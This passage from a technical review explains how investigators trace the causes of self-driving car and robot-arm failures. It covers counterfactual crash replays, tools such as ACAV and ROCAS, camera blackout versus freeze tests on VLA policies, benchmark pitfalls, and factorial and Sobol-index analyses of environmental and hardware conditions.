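| Planning | 925 | 100% | 82.56% | 85.73% |

Precision is the share of ACAV's positive findings that were right, and recall is the share of crashes with the relevant causal event in which ACAV found it. ACAV was therefore right every time it attributed a crash to the planted fault, but it missed more than a sixth of the planning cases. In 105 of the 142 crashes it got wrong, it found related events but did not identify the right one. For example, a car that overtook too fast in the rain might also skid.

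Accuracy is higher than recall because it also counts crashes in which ACAV correctly reported that the relevant event was absent. The published rates imply that about 200 of ACAV's 1,064 correct answers were of this kind. The paper does not explain how the researchers established that the event was absent.

The test also favors ACAV, because ACAV selects the event that lasts longest as the main cause, and a planted fault that affects every nearby vehicle tends to last a long time. A real error might last a third of a second and still make the crash unavoidable. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their planted faults do not reflect real ones but argue that the resulting crashes are similar.

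ACAV also depends on what the software records. When the researchers applied it to Autoware, the messages contained no priorities for other road users and no field for the planner's decisions, so ACAV could find wrong trajectories, wrong speeds and loss of control, but not wrong priorities or bad decisions.

### Changing the scene, then the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) finds the cause of a crash by re-running it with changes. It first reproduces the crash in a simulator from the recorded positions of the vehicles. It then alters the surroundings, but not the driving software, until the crash no longer happens. In one case, an open-source driving system called LAV stopped abruptly behind a red truck in a roundabout. LAV drove on when the truck was removed from the simulation, which showed that the truck had triggered the stop.

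This step also produces a similar run without a crash. ROCAS compares the messages that modules exchanged in the two runs and looks for when each module's messages began to differ by more than the usual noise. In a crash where Apollo treated a slow car as stationary, the prediction messages diverged at 4.5 seconds, planning at 7.0 and control at 7.1, when the crash occurred. ROCAS therefore selected the prediction module to examine.

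Finally, it restores the original surroundings and changes the selected module's settings. The search favours small changes and penalizes any that alter the car's path before the crash. Without that penalty, the easiest solution would be to keep the car parked. In the roundabout, LAV's image model gave a braking probability of about 0.2, which exceeded the software's braking threshold of 0.1. Raising that threshold prevented the stop.

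The researchers tested ROCAS on 144 simulated crashes and emergency stops, which they grouped into 12 types.

| What happened | Cases | Module | Setting that prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo treated a slow car as stationary | 37 | Prediction | Speed limit for "stationary": 0.99 to 0.50 |
| Apollo stopped although it could fit between two vehicles | 3 | Planning | Side clearance: 0.6 to 0.2 |
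| Apollo turned left into an oncoming truck | 3 | Planning | Minimum overtaking distance: 10 to 40 |
| Apollo overtook a turning vehicle too aggressively | 43 | Planning | Yield distance: 5 to 2 |
| Apollo wavered between overtaking and yielding | 36 | Planning | Overtaking time buffer: 3 to 2 |
| Apollo hit a truck that was skidding | 2 | Planning | Safety buffer: 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Apollo and another vehicle collided from the side or rear | 4 | Perception | None found |
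| LAV hit a kerb or roadside plants | 3 | Perception | None found |
| LAV mistook a red truck for a red light | 5 | Perception | Braking threshold: 0.1 to 0.2 |
| LAV reacted to the wrong traffic light | 2 | Perception | Braking threshold: 0.1 to 0.9 |
| LAV turned right into a wide truck | 2 | Planning | Distance threshold, moving objects: 2.5 to 3.5 |
| LAV mispredicted a cyclist's path and braked hard | 4 | Prediction | Distance threshold, stationary objects: 1.0 to 0.5 |

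Apollo has 1,114 settings. The planning module has 222, the most of any main module, so ROCAS never had to search more than 20% of the total. The paper reports that ROCAS cut the number of settings to search by 85.8% on average, but this average weights four modules equally, and most of the Apollo cases involved planning, where the reduction was about 80%. Narrowing the search was still essential, because without it the researchers could not find a responsible setting within 12 hours.

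ROCAS found no setting for two of the crash types because the driving software lacked a necessary feature. Apollo had no function for avoiding vehicles that approached from the side or rear while it stood still. LAV left its path when it had no feasible route to its destination, and it could not reverse out of a corner. ROCAS had selected perception in both types, but no perception setting could add these functions. It still identified the vehicle or building involved in both types.

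Some of the successful changes would have been hard to guess. When Apollo hit a turning vehicle, lowering the yield distance from 5 to 2 prevented the crash, while raising it to 10, which seemed safer, did not. The setting determines how far before the other vehicle Apollo plans to stop. With a large value, the stopping point was so close to Apollo that it could not stop in time, so the planner discarded the option to yield.

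ROCAS needs a driving system with separate modules. If a single network does all the driving, ROCAS can identify the truck that triggered a stop, but there is no module or setting for it to select as the cause.

### Restarting shortly before the crash

ROCAS starts from a crash and looks for a setting that caused it. Avoidable-failure analysis first checks whether the planner could have prevented the crash, which helps engineers decide which crashes to study. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewind a simulation to 2 seconds before the collision, roughly a human driver's reaction time, and continue it with a modified planner. The other vehicles can respond to the change, unlike vehicles in a recording.

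The method tries up to 100 combinations of the planner's three adjustable settings. If none avoids the crash, it replaces the planner with a separate driving program trained to choose the action with the lowest estimated risk of collision. Across 60,000 simulated drives at an intersection, the tested planner had 511 collisions:

- New settings avoided 241 of them.
- The substitute program avoided another 136.
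- Neither method avoided the other 134.

The first group suggests that the planner needs retuning, and the second that it needs a different design. Calling the last group "unavoidable" is too strong, since a longer search or a better substitute might have found a way out. Still, some of these crashes seem to have been beyond the planner's control, such as a cluster in which another car left its course and drove straight at the test vehicle.

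The classification also depends on how far back the simulation restarts. In Tempe, a restart 2 seconds before the crash would have been slightly too late for the car to stop fully within Uber's braking limits. The police estimated that the car itself could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have been enough to stop in time. The crash might therefore fall into the second group if the simulation restarts at 2 seconds, and into the first if it restarts at 4.

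The tested vehicles were also much slower than Uber's. Their top speed was 2 metres per second and they could brake at 1 metre per second squared, so they needed at most 2 seconds to stop. At city speeds, the same restart time would probably leave more crashes in the last group.

### When preventing a crash does not identify its cause

Changing a setting can prevent a crash even if the original setting did not cause it. If Uber had limited its test cars to 40 kilometres per hour, as it did when it resumed testing, the car could have stopped in a much shorter distance, but its predictions would not have been better.

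In the ROCAS study, a car driven by Apollo's software collided with a skidding truck. Widening the software's safety buffer from 0.1 to 1 prevented the crash, but Feng and colleagues warn that this might cause unnecessary stops elsewhere. They read the code that used the buffer and found that it treated the truck as pointing along its path. The truck was skidding at a different angle on the wet road, so part of it extended into the car's lane. When the researchers gave the software the truck's real angle, the car stopped in time with the original buffer.

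The fix for LAV's reaction to the wrong traffic light raises a similar concern. Raising the braking threshold to 0.9 prevented the stop, but LAV would no longer brake for a real red light if the braking probability were 0.8. The researchers tested all their new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the driving systems completed more drives than with the old settings. This is somewhat reassuring, but small variations on known crashes may include few ordinary red lights.

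Feng and colleagues reply that ROCAS shows engineers where to look, and that a person still has to work out why the setting matters. This worked well in the truck case because the false angle was in the same calculation as the buffer. The reply is less convincing when the fault is in another module. A larger buffer in the planner could also compensate for a badly calibrated camera, and reading the planner's code would not reveal the camera's error.

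Changing either the buffer or the angle prevents the crash, so re-running cannot show which value was wrong. The second step of the investigation shows this by comparing each value with what was really there. The angle was wrong, while the buffer was only a margin and would have been sufficient if the angle had been right. An investigator should therefore report whether a change would have prevented the crash separately from whether the original value was wrong.

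The second claim may be impossible to settle for a learned component, because there is often no specification to check it against. An engineer could either raise LAV's threshold or retrain its image model to output a lower braking probability for the red truck, and a successful re-run would support either repair.

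## Measuring how much each sensor contributes

An engineer can often correct a software module's output, but an investigator who suspects a camera rarely has a better image to put in its place. The usual method is to take the sensor's data away and measure how much worse the system does. The contribution of sensor s is then

C(s, r) = v(all sensors) − v(sensor s replaced by r),

where v is a measure of success, such as the share of tasks a robot completes, and r is what the system receives in place of the sensor's data. A network that expects an image must receive some image, so the investigator always has to choose an r.

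That choice can reverse the result. In the warehouse collision, the robot hits the box at 0.89 metres per second. Suppose the image turns black when the box is 3 metres away, and the robot halts whenever that happens. With the usual delay of 0.2 seconds, it stops 1.6 metres short of the box, so the camera seems to have done harm. If the image freezes at 3 metres instead, the robot never gets the closer view in which it would have detected the box, and hits it at the full 2 metres per second. The camera then seems to have helped.

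### Choosing a replacement

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tried several replacements on two VLA policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T. The policies controlled a robot arm in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. Each policy received one image from a scene camera facing the tabletop and one from a camera on the arm's wrist. The table shows how often π0.5 with proprioception succeeded on one group of ten tasks, with 150 runs per condition.

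| What the policy received | Scene camera altered | Wrist camera altered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Black image | 23.3% | 21.3% |
| First image, frozen | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Image with the objects hidden | 42.0% | 2.7% |
| Image with the robot hidden | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Image with the robot's fingers hidden | 95.3% | 59.3% |

The simulator hid an object or part of the robot by leaving it out of one camera's image but keeping it in the physical simulation, so the arm could still touch it. Comparison runs with the same rendering but nothing hidden succeeded 94.7% to 96.0% of the time.

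Success falls by 72.0 percentage points when a black image replaces the scene camera's image, and by 92.6 when a frozen image does. In a further test, the researchers replaced the numbers that the network computes from the scene image with their averages over normal training images. Success was then 64.7%, so the camera's contribution by this measure is only about 31 points.

Hiding only the objects from the wrist camera reduced performance more than blacking out its whole image, although a black image hides the objects too. GR00T showed the same pattern, with 0.0% success when only the objects were hidden and 8.0% when the whole image was black. One possible reason is that a picture of an empty table looks normal, so the policy acts as if there were nothing to grasp. Suh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

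The researchers also ran a gentler test with ordinary images, in which one camera's image was current and the other's was ten frames old. They compared the resulting movement command with the commands for two current images and for two old ones, and recorded which camera's image the command followed. Early in a task, π0.5 with proprioception followed the wrist camera in 77.0% of cases. While carrying an object, it followed the scene camera in 61.5%. A single figure for the whole task would not show this change. The test also has limits, because the researchers did not carry out the commands and kept only moments when the old and current images led to clearly different commands.

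### Equal failure rates, different dangers

The main experiment covered three groups of tasks, with 450 simulated runs per condition. The researchers trained two versions of each policy, one with proprioception and one without.

| Camera input | π0.5 with | π0.5 without | GR00T with | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1% | 94.4% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Scene black | 28.9% | 9.1% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
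| Wrist black | 13.1% | 1.8% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Scene frozen | 5.8% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| Wrist frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Losing the wrist camera usually did more harm than losing the scene camera, and freezing a camera's image did at least as much harm as blacking it out. But success rates don't show what the arm does when it fails. On the ten tasks for which Suh and colleagues measured physical effects, GR00T without proprioception never succeeded with a black or frozen wrist image. At least one joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit in 18.0% of runs with the black image and 90.0% of runs with the frozen one. The contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps (a quarter of a second) in none of the runs with the black image and 33.3% of those with the frozen one.

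For π0.5 with proprioception, the arm touched objects other than its target in 19.5% of time steps with a frozen wrist image and 1.4% with a black one. Success rates differed here (0.0% with the frozen image and 21.3% with the black one), so the contact rates are harder to compare.

A frozen image probably has these effects because it is correct at first. During the first 20 steps after the wrist image froze, the arm's movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as in normal runs. Between steps 50 and 79 (about 2.5 to 4 seconds into the run), they had almost nothing in common with those in normal runs. If the frozen image shows the hand short of a cup, the policy may keep moving the hand forward after it has reached the cup. A short test can miss the problem. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, freezing caused more speed violations than blackout over the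 whole run, but π0.5 showed no difference in the first 50 steps after the fault.

Blackout was more dangerous than a frozen image once the gripper had closed. If the wrist image turned black at that point, π0.5 without proprioception dropped the object in 28.7% of runs and GR00T in 42.7%, compared with 6.7% for both when the image froze. The versions with proprioception also dropped objects slightly more often under blackout, but those differences could be due to chance.

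Suh and colleagues then tested π0.5 on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. With proprioception, the arm succeeded in all ten normal trials, nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen scene image and none with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successful blackout trials, it touched something it should not have. These results support the simulated finding that the wrist camera matters most, but ten trials are too few to establish how much blackout and freezing differ. Unlike the simulated arm, the real arm did not consistently move closer to its joint limits when images froze.

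### Proprioception as a backup

With normal images, proprioception seems to contribute nothing to π0.5, which succeeded slightly more often without it (94.4% compared with 93.1%). With a black scene image, it adds 19.8 points. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

(28.9 − 9.1) − (93.1 − 94.4) = 21.1 points.

For GR00T, it is 15.6 points. An engineer who tested proprioception only with working cameras might remove it to save money, and learn what it contributed only after a camera failed.

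The Shapley value averages the two cases. For π0.5, it gives proprioception 9.25 points and the scene camera 74.75, which add up to the 84-point fall when both are missing. These shares mix two methods, because the researchers blacked out the camera in a trained policy but removed proprioception by training a separate policy without it.

Proprioception can help when a camera's view of the arm is blocked, but joint readings can't show where objects are. In the hidden-content tests, when Suh and colleagues hid most of the arm from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 63.3% of runs with proprioception and 18.7% without it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 2.7% of runs with or without proprioception. In the failed runs with hidden objects, proprioception still reduced contact with other objects from 12.6% to 9.5% of time steps.

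When the wrist image froze at the start of a run, π0.5 touched other objects more often with proprioception (19.5% of time steps) than without it (12.6%), so proprioception did not make every failure safer.

### A camera benchmark that mostly measured another camera

LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions, includes tasks that move or turn the scene camera to measure how often a policy still succeeds. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, checked what that score measures by masking each camera of Cosmos Policy, a published robot policy that predicts future video frames along with its movements. They ran 1,200 trials per condition on the altered-camera tasks.

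| Masking | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 80.5% |
| Scene camera black | 66.6% |
| Scene camera replaced by noise | 69.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 0.2% |

The policy could still do two-thirds of the tasks without any image from the scene camera, which is the one the benchmark alters. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view hardly changes when the benchmark moves the scene camera. A policy can therefore score well by relying on the wrist camera, even if it copes badly with a new view of the scene.

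In a second comparison that supports this, Huang and colleagues trained a version with only the scene camera. It succeeded on 93.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 98.5% for the original, but on only 26.0% of tasks with an altered scene camera, compared with 79.5% for the original. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, scores 56.4% on the benchmark's official leaderboard with a wrist camera and 10.4% without one.

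The benchmark score still indicates whether a robot with both cameras will keep working if someone knocks the scene camera. But it is poor evidence that the network can recognize a scene from a new angle, which is what a camera benchmark usually aims to measure. Using the score to compare a policy that has a wrist camera with one that doesn't would be especially misleading. Anyone who publishes such a score could also report the result with the scene camera masked, which takes no new training.

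Huang and colleagues point out that success without an input proves the input was unnecessary, whereas failure may only mean that the replacement confused the network. The 66.6% success rate without the scene camera is therefore strong evidence that most of these tasks don't require it, but the 0.2% rate without the wrist camera doesn't prove that the tasks require the wrist camera.

The two contributions, 13.9 and 80.3 points, add up to more than the policy's 80.5% success rate because a task that fails when either camera is masked counts towards both. They therefore also can't be shares of the policy's success.

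### The open-loop trap

Open-loop tests can hide a sensor's contribution altogether. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a small VLA policy with a version that received no proprioception. They gave both versions images from recorded demonstrations and measured how far each one's movements were from the demonstrator's. Without proprioception, the errors were 0.93 to 1.03 times those of the full policy, so removing proprioception seemed to make no difference.

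When the policies controlled the simulated arm, the full policy succeeded on 99.6% of tasks in LIBERO's Object group and the other version on 18.2%. On a group of longer tasks, success fell from 85.2% to 2.0%.

LIBERO's scenes vary little, so the network can largely estimate the arm's position from the recorded images. Once the policy controls the arm, small errors add up and take it to positions that no demonstration covers.

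To check whether the missing sensor was responsible, Chen and colleagues saved the state of the simulation during successful runs of the full policy and failed runs of the version without that sensor. They restarted both policies from each saved state. The table shows how often each policy then succeeded, with 36 attempts per cell.

| Restart point | Full policy | Without proprioception |
|---|---|---|
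| Successful run, before the grasp | 100.0% | 38.9% |
| Successful run, at the grasp | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Failed run, before the grasp | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Failed run, at the grasp | 91.7% | 5.6% |

The full policy recovered almost all the failed runs, so those runs could still succeed when it took over. The version without proprioception did better from the full policy's positions than from its own, which suggests that its earlier errors had made the task harder. But it still failed at least half the time from those positions, so accumulated errors explain only part of its failures.

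Not every robot arm needs proprioception. In the camera-fault study, π0.5 succeeded on 94.4% of LIBERO tasks without it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, trained π0.5 for 45 simulated kitchen tasks. It succeeded in 54.6% of runs without robot state and in 55.7% to 57.7% with it, depending on how the state entered the network. Only the best of the five designs had a gain whose 95% interval excluded zero (0.2 to 6.1 points). That gain may not come entirely from proprioception, because the state included the position of the robot's base in the room.

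Proprioception contributes from about zero to 83 points across these studies. Chen and colleagues used a much smaller network and let it carry out ten movements before receiving new images, whereas Suh and colleagues let π0.5 carry out five. Either difference might matter, but neither group tested this.

### Masking a sensor or retraining without it

Masking a camera's input to a trained network gives the network inputs unlike those in its training data. If the network then fails, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Retraining without the camera removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't measure how much the original network relied on the camera, because the new network can learn to use other sensors instead.

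Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with a black image replacing the camera's in 20% of the training samples. Its success rate with the scene camera black rose from 22.0% to 94.7%. The black image contained no more information than before, so most of the original failures came from the policy's lack of practice without that camera.

The training did not include frozen images, but it also helped with them. Success rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with a frozen scene image and from 0.0% to 30.0% with a frozen wrist image.

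The Cosmos results show a similar gap for the wrist camera. In a small trial on ordinary tasks, the original policy succeeded in 37 of 180 runs (21%) with its wrist camera masked. The version that Huang and colleagues trained without a wrist camera succeeded in 93.2% of runs. The scene camera is therefore nearly sufficient for these tasks, although the masking result alone would suggest that the wrist camera is essential.

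On harder tasks, retraining may not make up for the loss. In *TAVIS*, Spigler (2026) trained policies for simulated humanoid robots that have to look for objects before picking them up. Each policy had two wrist cameras and either a head camera it could turn or a fixed wide-view camera. The table compares these policies with new ones trained without the wrist cameras, with 96 runs per task.

| Policy and task | Main camera | With wrist cameras | Retrained without them |
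|---|---|---|---|
| π0, average of five tasks | Head | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| π0, average of five tasks | Fixed | 38.8% | 22.5% |
| Diffusion Policy, following a coloured card | Head | 47.9% | 49.0% |
| Diffusion Policy, following a coloured card | Fixed | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Diffusion Policy, finding a red cube | Head | 42.7% | 15.6% |
| Diffusion Policy, finding a red cube | Fixed | 30.2% | 6.2% |

In the card task, the robot looks at a card whose colour indicates which of two objects to lift. The Diffusion Policy with a head camera performed this task just as well without wrist cameras, but it needed them to find a cube among other objects.

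Random differences between training runs limit these comparisons, because Spigler trained only one policy per condition without wrist cameras, though he trained the original π0 policies three times. With the head camera, the original policies averaged between 46.7% and 54.6%, so the fall to 27.5% without wrist cameras is well below that range. With the fixed camera, they averaged between 23.8% and 38.8%. The result without wrist cameras, 22.5%, is just below the weakest of those runs, so the wrist cameras may have contributed much less than the 16 points in the table suggest.

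Zhao and colleagues base every claim about a design on separately trained policies, because changing a finished network may only reveal how that network reacts to the change. This rule is sensible for a company deciding whether its next robot needs a wrist camera, but an accident investigator has to explain what the installed network did, and a retrained network is a different system. It is better for the investigator to mask the sensor in the original network, try several replacement inputs, and include any fault that the logs suggest. If the log shows the same camera image for two seconds, freezing the image is the right test, even if frozen images were unfamiliar to the network.

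### Cameras, lidar and radar in cars

Self-driving cars often combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. Combining their data into one estimate is called sensor fusion. A simple method for distance is a weighted average in which more precise sensors count for more. If the sensors' errors are independent and σᵢ is the typical error of sensor i, its weight is

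wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σ (1/σⱼ²),

where the sum covers all the sensors. Suppose the typical errors are 0.1 metres for lidar, 0.3 for radar and 1 for the camera. Lidar then gets 89.2% of the weight, radar 9.9% and the camera 0.9%. The combined estimate has a typical error of 9.4 centimetres. Without lidar, the error triples to 29 centimetres, while without the camera it rises only to 9.5.

The camera is still necessary, since only it can detect the colour of a traffic light. A sensor's contribution depends on the decision, so an investigator should measure it for the decision that went wrong rather than average it over all driving.

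The difference between missing and outdated data matters here too. Suppose the car approaches a parked lorry at 10 metres per second and the lidar stops working 30 metres away. If the software recognizes the failure, it drops the lidar and recalculates the weights. If the lidar keeps repeating its last reading, then after one second the true distance is 20 metres, but the fused estimate is

0.892 × 30 + 0.108 × 20 ≈ 28.9 metres.

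A test that only disconnects the lidar would miss this danger. Software that compares the sensors' readings could catch it, because a disagreement of 10 metres is far larger than their normal errors. When a neural network fuses the readings, there may be no fixed weight for each sensor, so the investigator has to mask or freeze each sensor and run the network again.

Some driving networks also receive the car's own speed and acceleration. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that networks given this information relied mainly on it and made little use of what they perceived of the road. The paper tested them on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and attributes the result partly to the simplicity of the driving scenes in that collection. The 2024 result does not establish how current networks behave.

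Recorded speed is such a useful input because it already reflects what the human driver saw. Suppose a driver sees a red light and brakes for 4 seconds, and an open-loop test checks the planner every half second. At the first check, the car has not yet slowed, so the planner needs the camera to predict the braking. At the other seven, the car is already slowing, so a planner without cameras can get roughly the right answer by assuming that the slowdown will continue. If that planner controlled the car, no human would start the braking, so the car would keep its speed and run the red light.

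An investigator can test whether a driving planner relies on the car's own motion rather than its cameras by changing one input at a time. If blacking out the cameras barely changes the planned path but altering the speed reading changes it a lot, the planner probably does. The investigator should focus on the moments just before the recorded driver brakes or turns, then repeat the test in a closed-loop simulator.

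## Separating the effects of surroundings and hardware

A robot can fail even if its sensors and software work as designed. The room may be darker than usual, someone may have knocked the camera's mount, or the brakes may be worn. An investigator can change these conditions one at a time, but some that do little harm alone are very harmful in combination.

### Factorial tests

Suppose a robot arm picks up cups in normal or dim light, with its camera in the standard position or shifted a few centimetres. The table shows how often it succeeds.

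| | Standard camera | Shifted camera |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 95% | 85% |
| Dim light | 80% | 20% |

A factorial test runs every combination of the chosen conditions. An engineer who instead changes one condition at a time, starting from a 95% success rate, finds that shifting the camera lowers the rate by 10 percentage points and dimming the light lowers it by 15. If these effects simply added together, the rate would be 70% when both conditions change. The actual rate is 20%, so the interaction is −50 points, which the engineer can discover only by testing both changes together.

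Engineers often summarize the results by dividing up the variance, which measures how much the success rates differ. The four rates average 70% and lie 25, 15, 10 and 50 points from that average. The variance is the average of the squares of these distances, 862.5. Success averages 90% in normal light and 50% in dim light, each 20 points from the 70% average, so light accounts for 20² = 400. The averages for the two camera positions are 87.5% and 52.5%, so camera position accounts for 17.5² = 306.25. The interaction between light and camera position accounts for the remaining 156.25. Light therefore explains about 46% of the variance, camera position 36% and their interaction 18%.

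The general formula for the share due to condition i alone, known as the first-order Sobol index, is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y),

where Y is the result and Xᵢ is the setting of condition i. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result at one setting of Xᵢ, taken over all settings of the other conditions. When the conditions vary independently, any variance left over after adding up these shares comes from interactions. Here Y is a success rate. If Y is the success or failure of a single run, chance differences between runs add to the total variance, and light's share falls to 19%.

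The shares also depend on the range of conditions tested. Suppose the dim room were less dark, so that the arm succeeded 93% of the time with the standard camera and 80% with the shifted one. Light's share would fall to 8% and the camera's would rise to 90% for the same robot. The shares also change with how often each condition occurs. If only a tenth of the tests used the original dim light, light would explain 56% and the camera 22%. An engineer who wants to know what matters in a particular warehouse should therefore test conditions that occur there, in realistic proportions.

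The success rates are more useful than the shares for explaining a single failure in dim light with a shifted camera. Restoring only the light would raise the chance of success from 20% to 85%, and restoring only the camera position would raise it to 80%.

### Benchmarks that vary the surroundings

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA policies on simulated tabletop tasks, changing seven conditions one at a time. The table shows the drop in success rate, in percentage points, for three of the policies and the average drop for all ten.

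| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera's view | 37.4 | 78.4 | 90.9 | 62 |
| Arm's starting pose | 59.9 | 87.6 | 44.9 | 60 |
| Image noise and blur | 20.4 | 14.8 | 69.9 | 40 |
| Object layout | 20.0 | 23.8 | 60.9 | 30 |
| Lighting | 11.3 | 14.6 | 36.1 | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 15.6 | 33.2 | 23.4 | 25 |
| Background | 4.7 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 23 |

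This ranking depends on how large each change was. Some tests moved the camera to twice its usual distance, and no common scale exists for comparing that with a new wall texture. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% success for another policy on the benchmark's 10,030 tasks, but warns that the categories differ in difficulty and that comparing them doesn't establish causes. Newer policies have also overcome some of the weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success overall and 96.2% with altered starting poses, but lists viewpoint changes and large rearrangements of the scene as unsolved.

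A single score for layout changes can combine very different effects. For five of the policies, adding extra objects to the table did little harm, but moving the target object reduced success sharply.

A small effect can also be misleading. Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by only 15.6 points, but the policy had largely ignored the instruction, so the small drop doesn't show that it understood the new wording. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they named a different object from the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the arm usually went for the original object.

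A changed condition may also never reach the policy. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes 80 runs of a real robot arm under four policies, half of them in about one eleventh of the usual room light. The camera images were barely darker, so the test revealed more about the cameras than the policies. Investigators who test lighting should therefore save the images the policy received and measure the room light.

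### Testing conditions in combination

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. It succeeded in 57.3% of runs with a moved camera, 39.1% with a different starting pose and 19.05% with both. Whether the combination is worse than expected depends on how separate effects should combine. The policy succeeded on 97.1% of unaltered tasks, so the separate losses are 39.8 and 58.0 points, and adding them predicts no successes at all. If each change instead leaves a fixed fraction of the successes, the prediction is

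57.3% × 39.1% / 97.1% ≈ 23.1%.

The arm did better than expected under the addition rule and worse than expected under the multiplication rule. Fei and colleagues used the multiplication rule and found that 12 of the 15 pairs differed significantly from its predictions. Anyone who reports an interaction should name the rule they used. The choice makes little difference in the cup example, where both rules predict a success rate of 70% to 72% and the arm succeeded only 20% of the time.

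Average success rates can also hide interactions in individual runs. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) tested six policies in 400 fixed situations. The study changed the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, instruction and execution of movements one at a time, then all at once.

At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six tests of separate changes but failed the test that combined them in 13.5% of situations. In another 13.75%, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. Because these two groups are nearly the same size, the share of situations in which it passed all six separate tests was only 0.25 percentage points below its success rate in the combined test, even though the results differed in more than a quarter of situations.

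For policies that choose movements partly at random, some reversals may be due to chance. A hypothetical policy that succeeded in 95% of runs under any conditions would fail at least one of six separate tests in 26% of situations, and would then usually pass the combined test. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for three policies that use randomness and found similar rates of reversal, but chance would also produce similar rates each time. Chance explains unexpected failures less well. The hypothetical policy would have them in only 4% of situations, while VLA-JEPA, one of the three policies tested, had them in about 23% at medium severity.

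Full factorial tests quickly become large, since seven conditions with two settings each have 128 combinations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested a real arm in 2,331 configurations to cover three tasks, three table heights, three camera positions and up to 121 object positions. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) proposes a procedure with fewer tests, which tests visual conditions separately and then combines only those that do significant harm. This would miss conditions that are harmful only when combined.

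### A wrist camera in a new position

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-VLA*, measured how a robot's success rate changes when its wrist camera is moved from its training position. In simulation, they moved the camera 2, 4 or 6 centimetres in seven directions. In half the runs, they also tilted it by 3, 6 or 9 degrees, with larger tilts for larger shifts. The table shows success rates, with 560 runs per cell. The adapter is a separate network that converts the numbers computed from a moved camera's image into those the policy would have received from the training position.

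| Camera shift | π0.5 | π0.5 with adapter | GR00T | GR00T with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98.2% | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| 2 cm | 90.5% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| 4 cm | 20.9% | 80.5% | 26.1% | 60.5% |
| 6 cm | 6.1% | 58.8% | 11.8% | 50.4% |

An engineer who tested only the 2-centimetre shift would conclude that the mount hardly matters. The published averages combine results from tilted and untilted cameras, so they do not show how much of the loss came from the tilt.

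The adapter works much like a substitution, because it corrects the policy's input and leaves the policy unchanged. At 4 centimetres, it recovered about 60 of the 74 points that π0.5 had lost. Most of that loss therefore occurred because the policy could not interpret the shifted image, rather than because objects left the camera's view.

On a real arm with 3D-printed mounts, π0.5 succeeded in 78% of runs with the standard mount and an average of 36.7% with nine altered ones. The adapter raised the average for the altered mounts to 48.7%, a much smaller gain than in simulation. Without the adapter, the arm approached the right object but failed to centre it between its fingers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy still lined the object up with the camera as it had learned to, although the camera no longer lined up with the gripper in the same way.

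*RoboLab* (2026), a separate simulation benchmark, also found that success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position, while moving the external camera did less harm.

### Worn parts, late outputs and memory errors

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists calibration drift, worn components, loose gears and random faults among the hardware problems that can spread into a robot's perception, planning and control.

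Vibration or heat can cause calibration drift, where a sensor's stored calibration gradually stops matching the sensor. If the software uses explicit calibration values, an investigator can correct them and run the software again. A VLA policy may have no such values, so the investigator has to move the camera back or use an adapter like the one in WARP-VLA.

**Actuator wear.** Worn motors or brakes change how a robot carries out a command without changing the command itself, so testing the software alone would not reveal the wear. Wear also changes how much other parts affect the outcome. Worn brakes could have the same effect as the dusty floor in the replayed warehouse collision, which increased the robot's stopping distance so much that the faster processor no longer prevented the collision.

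A correct output can cause a collision if it arrives late. Suppose perception correctly detects the box at 1.5 metres. With the usual processing delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot starts braking 1.1 metres from the box and stops 10 centimetres short. If an overheated processor increases the delay to 0.6 seconds, the robot starts braking only 0.3 metres away and hits the box at 1.67 metres per second.

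Now suppose the delay is normal, but perception wrongly reports an empty aisle until the box is 0.7 metres away. The robot again starts braking 0.3 metres from the box and hits it at the same speed. The robot moves identically in both collisions, so no one could tell them apart from a video.

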